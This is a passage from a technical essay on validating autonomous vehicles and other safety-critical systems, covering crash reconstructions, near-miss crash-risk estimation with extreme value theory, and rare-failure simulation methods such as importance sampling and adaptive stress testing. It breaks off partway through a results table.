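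That omission is serious. Suppose an aircraft was ready at Las Vegas but its pilots were stuck in Denver. The data would show a late or cancelled flight, and CalNF could account for it only by adjusting the quantities in the model. For cancellations, the main ones are the baseline cancellation rate and the number of aircraft, so a shortage of pilots could easily look like a shortage of planes. Dawson and colleagues' description of the reset doesn't settle which was short, because they write in one passage that Southwest moved crews between airports and in another that it moved empty planes.

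The cancellation rule adds to the doubt. The printed formula is

P(cancelled) = 1 − (1 − p) × σ(10 × available aircraft / departing flights)

where *p* is the baseline rate and σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. With a baseline of 2 percent, an airport with half the aircraft it needs cancels only 2.7 percent of its flights. One with a tenth cancels 28 percent, and one with none cancels 51 percent, although the text says that the probability approaches 1. To reproduce days on which more than half the flights disappeared, the fit must therefore either empty some airports almost completely or raise the baseline rate. The size of the inferred shortage may depend heavily on this curve.

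The cancellations could also have caused the shortage. A cancelled flight leaves its aircraft in the wrong city, so Monday's cancellations produce a shortage on Tuesday, whatever the reason for them. Both processes probably operated at once, and they are hard to separate with four days of data.

Finally, nobody outside the airline can compare the inferred numbers with the real ones. The benchmark scores for CalNF don't fill this gap, because the smaller airline benchmark did not test whether the method can infer an aircraft shortage. Its unknowns were all travel, service and turnaround times. Southwest's records of where each plane spent the night would show whether there was a shortage. Showing that the shortage caused the cancellations would require estimating what would have happened with enough aircraft in place.

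Dawson and colleagues are mostly careful about this and describe a possible mechanism. They suggest that aircraft numbers at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix might give early warning of another collapse. That could be true even if the shortage was only a symptom.

### Re-running a crash with a different driver

A more direct way to study causes is to reconstruct a failure in a simulator, change one thing and run it again. The Tempe investigation included two such tests. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded if Uber had left it on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber re-ran the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision.

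Both results should be discounted somewhat, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and Uber's engineers had spent six months changing the software with this crash in mind. Uber's test shows that they fixed a known fault, but not that the new version would handle an unfamiliar one. The NTSB also cites a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, which is stronger evidence because it used real sensors. In that test, a standard Volvo either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

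Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), all from Waymo, simulated the company's software in place of human drivers in fatal crashes for *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They began with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads outside the conditions Waymo's cars could handle, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other evidence without knowing what the reconstructions were for.

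In each crash, the initiator is the road user who first did something unexpected, such as running a red light, and the responder is the one who had to react. The researchers replaced one driver at a time, giving 52 simulations of initiators and 39 of responders.

If the original driver was speeding, a Waymo car that kept to the speed limit might avoid the collision only because it arrived late. The researchers therefore worked out where the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted. They then placed the Waymo car far enough back, and adjusted its timing, so that both vehicles would reach that point together unless the Waymo car took action.

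When Waymo's software took the initiator's role, it avoided all 52 crashes. Obeying traffic lights and driving sober would prevent most of the errors that started these crashes, which makes this result less impressive. By the rule of three, 52 successes are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. In the responder's role, the software avoided 82 percent of the crashes and reduced the severity of another 10 percent. In the remaining 8 percent, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash.

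### Comparison with an attentive human

Many of the original drivers were drunk and others may have been distracted, so they are a weak standard of comparison. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. They call the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and acknowledge that no human drives so consistently. The modelled driver's reaction time depends on how quickly evidence of the danger builds up, and the driver then brakes or swerves about as hard as people do in real near-crashes.

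The comparison covers the 16 responder cases in which the Waymo car had to brake or steer urgently. The table combines this comparison with the earlier results. Some counts are derived from the published percentages.

| Outcome as responder | Waymo | Attentive model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided without urgent action | 20 | Same by design |
| Avoided by urgent action | 12 | 10 |
| Collided, less severely | 4 | 5 |
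| Collided, no less severely | 0 | 1 |
| Hit from behind | 3 | Not simulated |

Waymo's software avoided only two more collisions than the model in the 16 cases, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in estimated risk of serious injury is more informative because it also depends on how hard the vehicles hit. Waymo's software reduced this risk by 93 percent across the 16 cases, and the model reduced it by 84 percent.

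The model also takes over from the Waymo car at the moment of danger, so it starts with the car's speed and following distance, an advantage that a real driver might lack. The comparison therefore tests only emergency reactions and excludes the defensive driving that avoided 20 of the 39 crashes without any urgent action.

That shared starting point can complicate comparisons between software versions. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a larger programme of over 13,000 scenarios with a similar reference model. In one software release, earlier braking led to more simulated collisions. Relative to the reference model, the increase was only one collision, partly because the change in the car's behaviour also affected when the model began to react. If a new release drives into worse situations, the reference model can also perform worse.

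### How other road users would have reacted

Every re-run needs an assumption about how the road users who were not replaced would behave. In the 2021 study, the other road user never reacts, even if they braked in the original crash. Scanlon and colleagues regard this as conservative, since drivers usually do something to avoid a collision. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) supports them on this point. In the real crashes it analyses, drivers braked harder as the collision approached, whereas two existing scenario generators mostly had them accelerating.

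The assumption may not be conservative for pedestrians. In most of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the car slowed enough for the woman to walk clear but didn't stop before reaching her path. The simulations had her walking at a constant speed, whereas the real woman looked towards the car about a second before impact. If the simulated woman had frozen at that point, some of those 17 escapes might have been collisions.

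When a test driver takes over from Waymo's software, engineers simulate what the car would have done alone to find out whether the takeover prevented a crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that they first compare the simulated car with the recorded positions of other road users. A vehicle behind may appear to drive through the simulated car, because its driver was following a real car that moved differently. When this happens, the engineers also simulate the other driver's reaction. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using a model of normal human behaviour for this and calls it an active area of research.

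The choice of how simulated drivers react can change a safety record substantially. Of the 47 contacts that Waymo reported for 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, 29 occurred only in simulation. The count misses some real dangers if the simulated drivers react too well, and it records harmless takeovers as crashes if they react too slowly.

The reconstructions have two other limits. First, each uses a single version of events, apart from some variation in the timing of traffic lights, although police reports often leave speeds and positions uncertain. Second, all the crashes began with human failures. Scanlon and colleagues note that a widely deployed automated system might have a different set of crashes. Ten years of human crashes in Chandler include nothing like the fault in Tempe, where software repeatedly discarded a pedestrian's previous positions.

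### Sorting many failures into types

Nobody can investigate hundreds or thousands of failures as thoroughly as the Tempe crash. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses AI models to explain each failure briefly and then group the explanations into types.

The method starts at the moment of failure and works through the video in both directions, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept. A model that can interpret images then describes what happened and proposes a cause. A language model sorts all the explanations into types, which nobody has to define beforehand, then repeats this with differently worded instructions and merges the results. Finally, it assigns each failure to the types that fit best and marks any failure that fits none.

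The best test of accuracy uses RoboFail, a collection of robot failures in kitchen tasks. Experts had already written down the causes of these failures and defined eight types. The explanations matched the experts' in 76 percent of simulated failures and 57 percent of real ones, as judged by another language model. The merged list covered all eight expert types, while a single attempt covered 90 percent on average. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which are now old, so current models would probably do better.

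For driving, Gupta and colleagues used 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses, each about 40 seconds long. All came from cars with human drivers, because the researchers found no public collection of failure logs from autonomous vehicles. The resulting failure types resemble an official US classification of crash types and included rear-end collisions, failures to give way at intersections, unsafe lane changes and crashes in poor visibility. The videos had no expert labels, so the researchers could not measure how often the proposed causes were right.

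The clearest practical benefit was for an indoor robot that navigated by camera in a simulated office and often hit thin objects and blank walls. When the researchers collected 40,000 extra training examples in places with these features, the robot's failure rate fell from 46 to 18 percent. The same number of examples from throughout the building reduced it only to 34 percent. The failure types were therefore useful for deciding what data to collect, even without proof that every explanation was correct.

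Explaining an autonomous car's failures from video alone would be harder. In the kitchen tests, the model also received the robot's planned actions, which helped it distinguish a bad plan from a clumsy movement, but the dashcam videos came with nothing equivalent. In the Tempe crash, the car's radar detected the woman more than three seconds before she appeared on camera, and NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found that people could see much further than the video suggests. A model given only the forward-facing video might reasonably classify the crash under poor visibility, because the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

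## Crash risk estimated from near misses in traffic

Counting enough crashes to estimate their rate can take years, and investigating a single crash doesn't reveal how often similar ones will happen. Near misses are much more common. Analysts can measure how close each one came to a collision, see how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer, and extend that trend to the point of contact to estimate the crash rate. This method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

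Analysts use near misses in traffic to estimate crash risk, so their estimates depend on how they measure closeness to a crash. Liu and Feng instead wanted near misses as training examples of successful escapes.

### Measuring how close two road users came

For one car following another, time to collision is a simple division:

time to collision = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

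Time to collision is infinite if the car behind is no faster than the car ahead. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold below which it is critical.

At intersections, cars approach each other at an angle, so there is no single gap to divide by the closing speed. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a two-dimensional version of time to collision that treats each car as a rectangle moving at constant velocity. A program draws a line from each corner of one car in the direction of its velocity relative to the other car, and measures the distance along the line to the other rectangle. It then does the same from the other car's corners. The time to collision is the shortest of these distances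 divided by the relative speed. If no line hits, the cars are not on a collision course and the time is infinite.

Suppose one car is heading east and another north, both at 10 metres a second. Their relative velocity has a magnitude of 14.1 metres a second. If the shortest distance between the cars along the direction of that velocity is 21.2 metres, they will collide in 1.5 seconds unless one of them brakes or turns.

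Other versions of time-to-collision assume that each car keeps its current steering and acceleration instead of its velocity. The choice of version matters, because Salah and colleagues cite a finding that one-dimensional values can differ from higher-dimensional ones by about 20 percent, even below 1.5 seconds. They conclude that no single measure is valid everywhere. Post-encroachment time is an alternative for crossing paths. It is the interval between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. It requires no assumption about future movement, but it can only be measured after the encounter.

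Errors in the recordings are another problem. Salah and colleagues warn that tracking software tends to lose road users or swap their identities when two of them are negotiating who goes first. The most extreme values in a dataset may therefore include many of its worst measurement errors.

### Two models of the tail

Extreme value theory usually deals with large values, so analysts negate the time to collision. A value of −0.5 seconds is then more extreme than −1.5 seconds, and zero is a collision.

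The block-maximum method divides the observations into blocks, such as periods of 20 minutes, and keeps only the most extreme value in each. If each block contains many observations and certain other conditions hold, these maxima approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution:

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ sets where the maxima cluster, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how the tail ends. A block contains a crash if its maximum reaches zero:

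P(crash in a block) = 1 − exp{−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Adding these probabilities over all the observed blocks gives the expected number of crashes in the recording. To get a yearly figure, analysts multiply it by the number of blocks in a year and divide by the number of blocks observed.

The threshold-exceedance method keeps every encounter more extreme than a threshold *u*. The amount by which an encounter passes the threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution, which has its own scale σ:

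P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Contact is at an excess of −u, so the chance that a near miss turns out to be a crash is:

R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

With *n* near misses in *t* hours of observation, the expected number of crashes in *T* hours is n × R × T/t.

If the shape parameter ξ is negative, the model gives zero probability to values more than σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold. If ξ is zero, the tail decays exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavier and extreme events are more likely.

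The block method discards the second-worst encounter in a block even if it was worse than anything in the other blocks. The threshold method uses more of the data, but the analyst has to choose the threshold. Ordinary driving distorts the fit if the threshold is too mild, and few encounters remain if it is too strict. Analysts also have to keep only the worst reading from each encounter, because successive readings of the same two cars are not independent.

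### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example, suppose the threshold is −1.5 seconds, the scale is 0.4 and the shape is −0.2. Then 1 − ξu/σ is 0.25 and −1/ξ is 5, so the chance that a near miss is a crash is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. If an analyst recorded 50 near misses in 200 hours, the model would predict about two crashes a year.

Only the shape parameter changes in the next table. A crash is possible only if the tail extends at least 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold.

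| Shape | Length of tail beyond threshold | Crashes per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 2.67 s | 4 |
| −0.20 | 2.00 s | 1 |
| −0.25 | 1.60 s | 0.015 |
| −0.27 | 1.48 s | 0 |

Changing the shape parameter by 0.05 multiplies the estimated crash risk by four in one direction and divides it by 64 in the other. A slightly larger change in the second direction reduces the estimate to zero.

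In practice, analysts estimate the scale from the same data, and errors in the two estimates partly cancel. With a model fitted to 1,000 near misses, a standard large-sample approximation that allows for this gives a 95 percent range of about 0.3 to 3.5 crashes per thousand near misses. With 100 near misses, the range is about 0.02 to 60, which is almost useless.

For comparison, an analyst who saw one crash among the 1,000 near misses and used only that count would get an exact Poisson range of 0.03 to 5.6 crashes. The tail model is more precise, but only if its assumptions hold all the way to contact. Its estimate depends mostly on a shape parameter that the data determine poorly, and its range doesn't include errors from the choice of threshold or closeness measure.

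### Estimates from automated cars' recordings

Self-driving cars record the traffic around them, so they can collect near misses between other vehicles as well as their own. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings that Waymo's cars made at six sites, two each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Some pairs of vehicles in the data are both human-driven, and others are a human-driven vehicle and a Waymo car, so the results describe mixed traffic and don't measure the safety of Waymo's software.

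Each recording lasts only 20 seconds, too short to divide into ordinary blocks. The researchers instead treated each pair of vehicles that came within three seconds of a collision as a block, which gave 45 to 108 values per site and 422 in total. Every site exceeds a commonly cited minimum of 30 values, but the theory concerns the maximum of many roughly independent readings within each block. Each pair supplies at most 200 readings, and these are not independent because each is almost the same as the one before.

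The measure of closeness also has problems. It represents each vehicle as a circle. A circle enclosing a typical car has a radius of about 2.6 metres, so two cars passing safely in lanes 3.5 metres apart could count as colliding. The researchers also kept only times between 0.1 and 3 seconds. At four of the six sites the smallest value is exactly 0.1, so the lower cut-off may have removed some of the most dangerous encounters.

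In Phoenix, the estimated shape parameter depends strongly on the model. It is −0.546 in a simple model with the same location and scale for every pair, and 0.015 when the location and scale can vary with the vehicles' speeds and accelerations. Changing the shape from −0.546 to 0.015 while keeping the simple model's location and scale raises the crash probability per pair from about 0.05 percent to 16 percent.

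The second model's own baseline values give a crash risk of about 8 percent, or about eight crashes among the 106 Phoenix pairs, which is far too many for ordinary traffic. Yet this model fits the near misses better than the simple one does, so a good fit to near misses doesn't guarantee a sensible crash estimate.

Anis and colleagues had no crash records to check their estimates against, because the recordings omit exact places and dates. Instead, they tested their preferred model on near misses they had not used to fit it. Across the six sites, the model predicted 83 encounters with a time to collision below 0.9 seconds, and 76 occurred. It predicted 22 below 0.5 seconds, and 15 occurred. It predicted 4.8 below 0.2 seconds, and two occurred. The last difference could be due to chance, but the relative error grows as encounters get closer to a crash, where the estimate matters most.

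*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) presents a later model that covers a whole road, using ten intersections and 18 one-way stretches of Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. The data come from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recordings made by automated test cars, but the near misses involve all the motor vehicles around those cars. The model replaces the circles with rectangles and adds near misses with kerbs and medians, which often come before a car runs off the road.

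They fitted the model to 70 percent of the near misses and tested whether it could pick out the most severe of the rest. The areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, were:

| Near miss with | Between intersections | At intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kerb or median | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The scores for near misses between vehicles are less impressive than they look because the model's inputs partly contain the answer. The inputs include the relative speed and distance at the moment when the time to collision was shortest. On a straight road, dividing that distance by that speed gives the time to collision. A system that had to warn drivers in advance would not have those values.

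Smoothing may also affect the tail. The researchers fitted a simple curve to each vehicle's speed over the full 11 seconds of a recording, which could flatten sudden braking. As in the earlier study, the model predicted too many of the most severe near misses.

Argoverse 2 was built to over-represent eventful scenes, so near misses are more common in it than in everyday traffic. Anis and colleagues acknowledge that their risk estimates apply only to such conditions and are not predictions of recorded crashes. They could not test the estimates against crashes on the road because the crash records had imprecise locations. The model may still help a city decide which intersections to inspect first, since that only requires ranking them by risk.

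### Predictions compared with recorded crashes

Liu and colleagues compared their predictions with police records of crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023 at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They took their near misses from a simulator, in which the drivers imitate humans, because a planner may want to assess an intersection before it is built.

They compared two kinds of simulated driver. One follows fixed rules for keeping its distance, and the other is a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. For each intersection, they ran five one-hour simulations, each matched to the real traffic volume between 8 and 9 on weekday mornings.

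The rule-based drivers produced no usable predictions. At four intersections the estimated shape parameter was below −1, where the standard fitting method is unreliable, and at the fifth the predicted number of crashes was zero. Earlier researchers had more success with these rules after adjusting them to recordings from each intersection, which is impossible for an intersection that hasn't been built.

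The learned drivers did better. The table compares their predictions with the recorded crashes per year. The predictions for the first intersection are back-calculated from the published average errors.

| Intersection | Recorded (95% interval) | Predicted, each run fitted separately | Predicted, runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | about 1 | about 0.7 or 1.3 |
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 |
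| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

When the researchers fitted each run separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the intervals. The intervals are wide because they come from only 17 crashes, so a guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every intersection would also fall within all five. But that guess relies on knowing the crash counts, whereas the method used no crash data and still correctly identified the most dangerous intersection.

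Pooling the five runs, which should make the estimates more reliable, cut the prediction for intersection b from 1.79 to 0.01. At intersection c, the pooled tail stops about 0.2 seconds short of contact, so the model gives crashes zero probability, although police recorded two there in three years. The jumps seen in the illustrative calculation also occur in this real application.

The conversion from tail probability to yearly crashes is also questionable. The printed formula, R × T/t, omits the number of near misses, and the published values suggest that the calculation did too. An intersection with ten times as many equally severe near misses would then get the same prediction. The formula also treats all 8,760 hours of the year as if they were the morning peak. The first error makes the predictions too low and the second too high, so some of the agreement with police records may be luck.

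Recordings of people's everyday driving offer separate support. Åsljung and colleagues used such recordings to estimate collisions. Betschinske and colleagues, who assessed ways to shorten road testing for assisted and automated driving, report that these estimates were consistent with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a test that counts failures. However, the estimates depended heavily on the closeness measure and on choices made in the fitting. Betschinske and colleagues consider the approach very promising but found no established criteria for choosing the measure. The main threat they identify is that a given system may not meet the conditions of extreme value theory.

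### Whether crashes lie on the same tail

All these estimates assume that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a driver who follows too closely. Such a driver usually brakes in time, sometimes only just in time, and eventually too late.

The assumption that near misses can predict crashes is less plausible when a car fails to detect something. Suppose that late braking causes 1,000 near misses and one crash over some distance. Over the same distance, a fault in the perception software makes the car fail to detect a stopped vehicle five times, and it crashes each time. The estimate based on near misses would be one crash, but there would be six. Recording more near misses would make the estimate more precise but no closer to six.

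Time to collision is especially poor at revealing perception failures. If two road users are on a collision course and neither reacts, the time falls steadily to zero and they collide. If they are not on a collision course and neither changes speed or direction, the time stays infinite, even if they pass within centimetres. A near miss by this measure therefore occurs only if someone brakes, accelerates or steers, but in the most worrying perception failures the car makes no attempt to avoid a collision.

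The Leeds simulations provide an unintended test of crash estimates based on near misses, because their learned drivers are a kind of automated driver and sometimes crashed. At intersection d they crashed 27 times in five simulated hours, equivalent to 47,304 crashes a year. The tail model fitted to near misses from the same simulations predicted 4.25 a year. At intersection c, the simulated rate was equivalent to 1,752 crashes a year, and the model predicted 0.24.

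Liu and colleagues attribute the unrealistic crashes to a lack of crashes in the training data, and treat them as a reason to predict from near misses instead. That makes sense if the goal is to predict human crashes. But the same result is a warning for anyone validating an automated driver, because the near misses resembled those of human drivers, and the fitted tail did not indicate that the software producing them would crash thousands of times more often than people do.

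One reply to the objection is that other road users react even when the automated car doesn't. A car that doesn't react to a cyclist may still have a near miss because the cyclist swerves. This reply doesn't apply when the obstacle can't move out of the way, such as a parked lorry.

Many perception failures are also partial. The Uber software in Tempe kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions but detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. If she had been a little further across the road, the same fault might have led to late braking and a near miss. With enough such cases, the recorded tail would include the fault, but it would probably not include one that appears only in a single rare combination of circumstances.

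Post-encroachment time, a different measure of closeness, can fill some of the gap because it would record a car passing just behind a pedestrian without reacting to her. If a car cannot detect pedestrians, such close passes should be more common than collisions, and an analyst could extrapolate from them to collisions.

The most direct reply is to measure how close the software came to an error instead of how close the car came to an object. Betschinske and colleagues describe such proposals for automatic emergency braking, where the failure of interest is braking for no reason. Each time the system misjudges a situation, engineers record how close it came to braking, then fit a tail distribution to those values to estimate how often it will brake by mistake.

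A related method splits false braking into two steps. Engineers count how often the software falsely predicts a collision, which is more common than false braking, and separately estimate how often such a prediction triggers the brakes. Multiplying the two gives the rate of false braking. The second estimate may change with each new version of the software, and there is no established way to correct it.

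Both methods require data from inside the system, which outsiders rarely have, and knowledge of which error to measure. The closest external check would be to predict a driverless fleet's crashes from its own near misses and compare the prediction with the actual crashes. None of these studies does that. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would allow a far stronger test than the 17 crashes in Leeds, but the company would have to release data on near misses from the same miles.

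## Simulation experiments that search for failures

The Leeds simulator produced crashes by accident, but other researchers use simulators to produce them deliberately. CalNF has to learn from a fixed set of records, whereas these researchers can simulate and label new cases for as long as their computing budget lasts.

Besides the simulator, this approach needs a disturbance model, *p*. This is a probability distribution over whatever the engineer can't control, such as sensor noise, gusts of wind or the movements of other drivers. A disturbance trajectory, *x*, lists the disturbance at every time step of a run and fully determines the outcome. The failures then have this distribution:

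p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise

Bayes' rule applies here again, with the disturbance model as the prior and the simulator's result as the likelihood. Some methods look for the most probable failure, others try to draw a representative sample of failures, and others estimate the total probability of failure.

### What random simulation costs

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws disturbances at random from the disturbance model, runs each one and counts the failures. With *N* runs and a failure probability of *P*, the standard error of the estimate is √(P(1 − P)/N). Dividing by *P* gives the relative error:

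relative error = √((1 − P) / (N × P))

For a relative error of 10 percent, *N* has to be about 100/P, which means the analyst needs about 100 failures, however rare they are. If one run in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar estimate for the same probability.

Realistic simulators are too slow for searches that need very many runs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a self-driving truck's software in simulations that took about 47 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at the study's cloud prices.

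### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing failures more often than they occur and then correcting for it. The analyst draws disturbances from a different distribution, *q*, called the proposal, which puts more probability on dangerous cases. The derivation multiplies and divides by *q* inside the integral that defines the failure probability:

P = ∫ 1[x fails] p(x) dx = ∫ 1[x fails] (p(x) / q(x)) q(x) dx

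The second integral is an average over draws from *q*, so the analyst can estimate it from *N* such draws:

P ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ fails] × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The ratio *p*/*q* is the importance weight. If the proposal makes a disturbance a thousand times more common than it really is, each failure that disturbance causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* gives some probability to every disturbance that can cause a failure.

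Suppose a car crashes only if the error in its distance sensor exceeds four standard deviations in the dangerous direction. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of a crash is about 1 in 31,600, and plain simulation would need 3.2 million runs to estimate it to within 10 percent. If the analyst instead shifts the error distribution to centre on four standard deviations, half of the runs crash. To correct for the shift, each crash is weighted by the probability density of its error under the original distribution divided by the density under the shifted one. The weight is 0.0003 for an error of four standard deviations and 0.000006 for an error of five. About 450 runs then give the same precision.

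The ideal proposal is the failure distribution itself, because every weight would then equal *P* and a single run would give the exact answer. Writing down this proposal requires knowing *P*, so the methods below try to approximate it.

### When the weights become unstable

A proposal can fit the failures closely and still give a useless estimate. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the same problem of exceeding four standard deviations. The bell curve that best matches the failures has a mean of 4.23 and a variance of only 0.047. It almost never draws an error of 6, but such an error would have a weight of about 1.5 million, compared with 0.00003 for a typical draw. The estimator's variance is infinite, but most sets of runs look stable because they contain no extreme draw.

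For a normal proposal in this problem, the variance of the estimate is finite only if the proposal's own variance is more than half that of the original disturbance. Lorek and colleagues extend this condition to mixtures of bell curves and enforce it during fitting. They ran their method 20 times on each of seven test problems. Without the constraint, 99 of the 140 runs returned zero or failed to return a finite number, and with it none did. They point out that a finite variance can still be too large to be useful.

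High dimensions make the weights unstable even when the proposal is wide enough. Suppose the proposal is off by a small δ standard deviations in each of *d* directions that don't affect the failure. Each direction multiplies the average squared weight by e^(δ²), so together they multiply it by e^(dδ²). With δ = 0.1 and 100 directions, the factor is 2.7, which the analyst can offset with 2.7 times as many runs. With 1,200 directions, as in one of the aircraft tests below, the factor is about 160,000. Six disturbances at each of 200 time steps are enough to give a run 1,200 directions.

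The proposal can also miss an entire group of failures. In a 51-dimensional test by Helal and Elvira, an earlier flow-based method estimated a failure probability of 3.0 in a million when the true value was 13.7 in a million. Its estimates varied by only about 3 percent between runs, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error. In 101 dimensions, Helal and Elvira's method, FAMIS, estimated 6.74 in a million against a true value of 6.85. It used 72,000 model runs, whereas plain simulation would need about 155 million for the same precision.

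### Flow-based proposals

Normalizing flows are attractive proposals because they can represent complicated distributions and still provide the exact density that the weights require. They are hard to train, however, when almost no random run fails. Gao and colleagues therefore train the flow on a series of easier events that lead up to the failure. For an aircraft hitting the ground, an engineer could first train the flow to produce descents below 100 metres, then below 50, and so on down to zero. At each stage, the method freezes the layers already trained and adds new ones, so the flow only has to learn a small change. Across ten test cases, it was more accurate than six other methods and used fewer simulations.

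In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train a normalizing flow on ordinary simulation results and then search the space of its input noise. Two kinds of failure that are far apart in the simulation results, with almost no results between them, can be easier to cover in the noise space. The table shows how far the estimated failure probability was from the true one when they used the same search algorithm in each space.

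| System | Failure probability | Search among results | Search in the flow's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.72% | 92% too low | 46% too high |
| Racing car | 0.62% | 96% too low | 4% too low |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.43% | 100% too low | 61% too low |

The flow clearly helps, but these failures are not very rare, and training it took a lot of simulation. Kruse and colleagues trained the F-16 flow on a million runs, which would contain about 4,300 failures. Counting those failures would give the probability to within about 1.5 percent, far better than the 61 percent error. The method makes more sense when engineers keep changing the definition of failure, since they can reuse the flow without running the simulator again.

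### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, or AST, looks for the most probable failure and doesn't estimate how probable failure is overall. It treats the search as a game for a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance, *a*. In Warner and colleagues' version, the rewards are:

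- log p(a) for each disturbance, so improbable disturbances cost more;
- 0 at the end of a run that fails;
- −α − c × d at the end of a run that doesn't, where *d* is the closest the vehicle came to another and α and *c* are constants.

The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole trajectory, so if the penalty for not failing is large enough, the agent's best strategy is to cause the most likely failure. The distance term guides the agent before it has found any failures, because the reward is higher the closer it comes to one.

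*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes an early practical use of the method, in which researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator had too many random parts for the agent to control each one, so the agent chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead. The researchers tested encounters involving two or three aircraft, compared ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace, and reported the results to the development team.

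Finding the most likely failure can help an engineer fix a fault, but it provides little information about other failures. An agent that has found one reliable way to cause a crash tends not to search for another, a problem researchers call mode collapse.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion-based failure sampling, or DiFS, tries to generate the whole range of failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model on progressively more severe runs:

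1. Draw disturbances from the disturbance model, run them and score each run by its robustness, a measure of how far it stayed from failure.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate disturbances for any requested robustness.
3. Request disturbances with a robustness between the current threshold and outright failure, and run them to find their true scores.
4. Lower the threshold so that half of the new runs fall below it (30 percent for the F-16), then retrain on the most severe runs collected so far.
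5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

They tested DiFS on a two-dimensional toy problem and four simulated machines. They first ran plain simulations to collect 1,000 genuine failures of each for comparison. The last column gives the computing time on a single processor core.

| System | Disturbance values | Failure | Frequency | Plain runs | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
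| Pendulum | 100 | Tips more than 30 degrees | 1 in 4,800 | 20 million | 3.5 |
| Car at an intersection | 96 | Comes too close to another car | 1 in 5,000 | 6 million | 4.2 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | Lands off the pad | 1 in 1.8 million | 2 billion | 520 |
| F-16 | 1,200 | Fails to avoid the ground | 1 in 9,100 | 10 million | 4.7 |

DiFS used at most 100,000 runs per system. The two baselines, AST and the cross-entropy method, used the same number. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a mixture of two bell curves to the most severe samples. The next table shows the results for the two systems with the most disturbance values. Coverage is the share of the 1,000 genuine failures with at least one generated sample nearby.

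| System and method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lander, DiFS | 67% | 88% |
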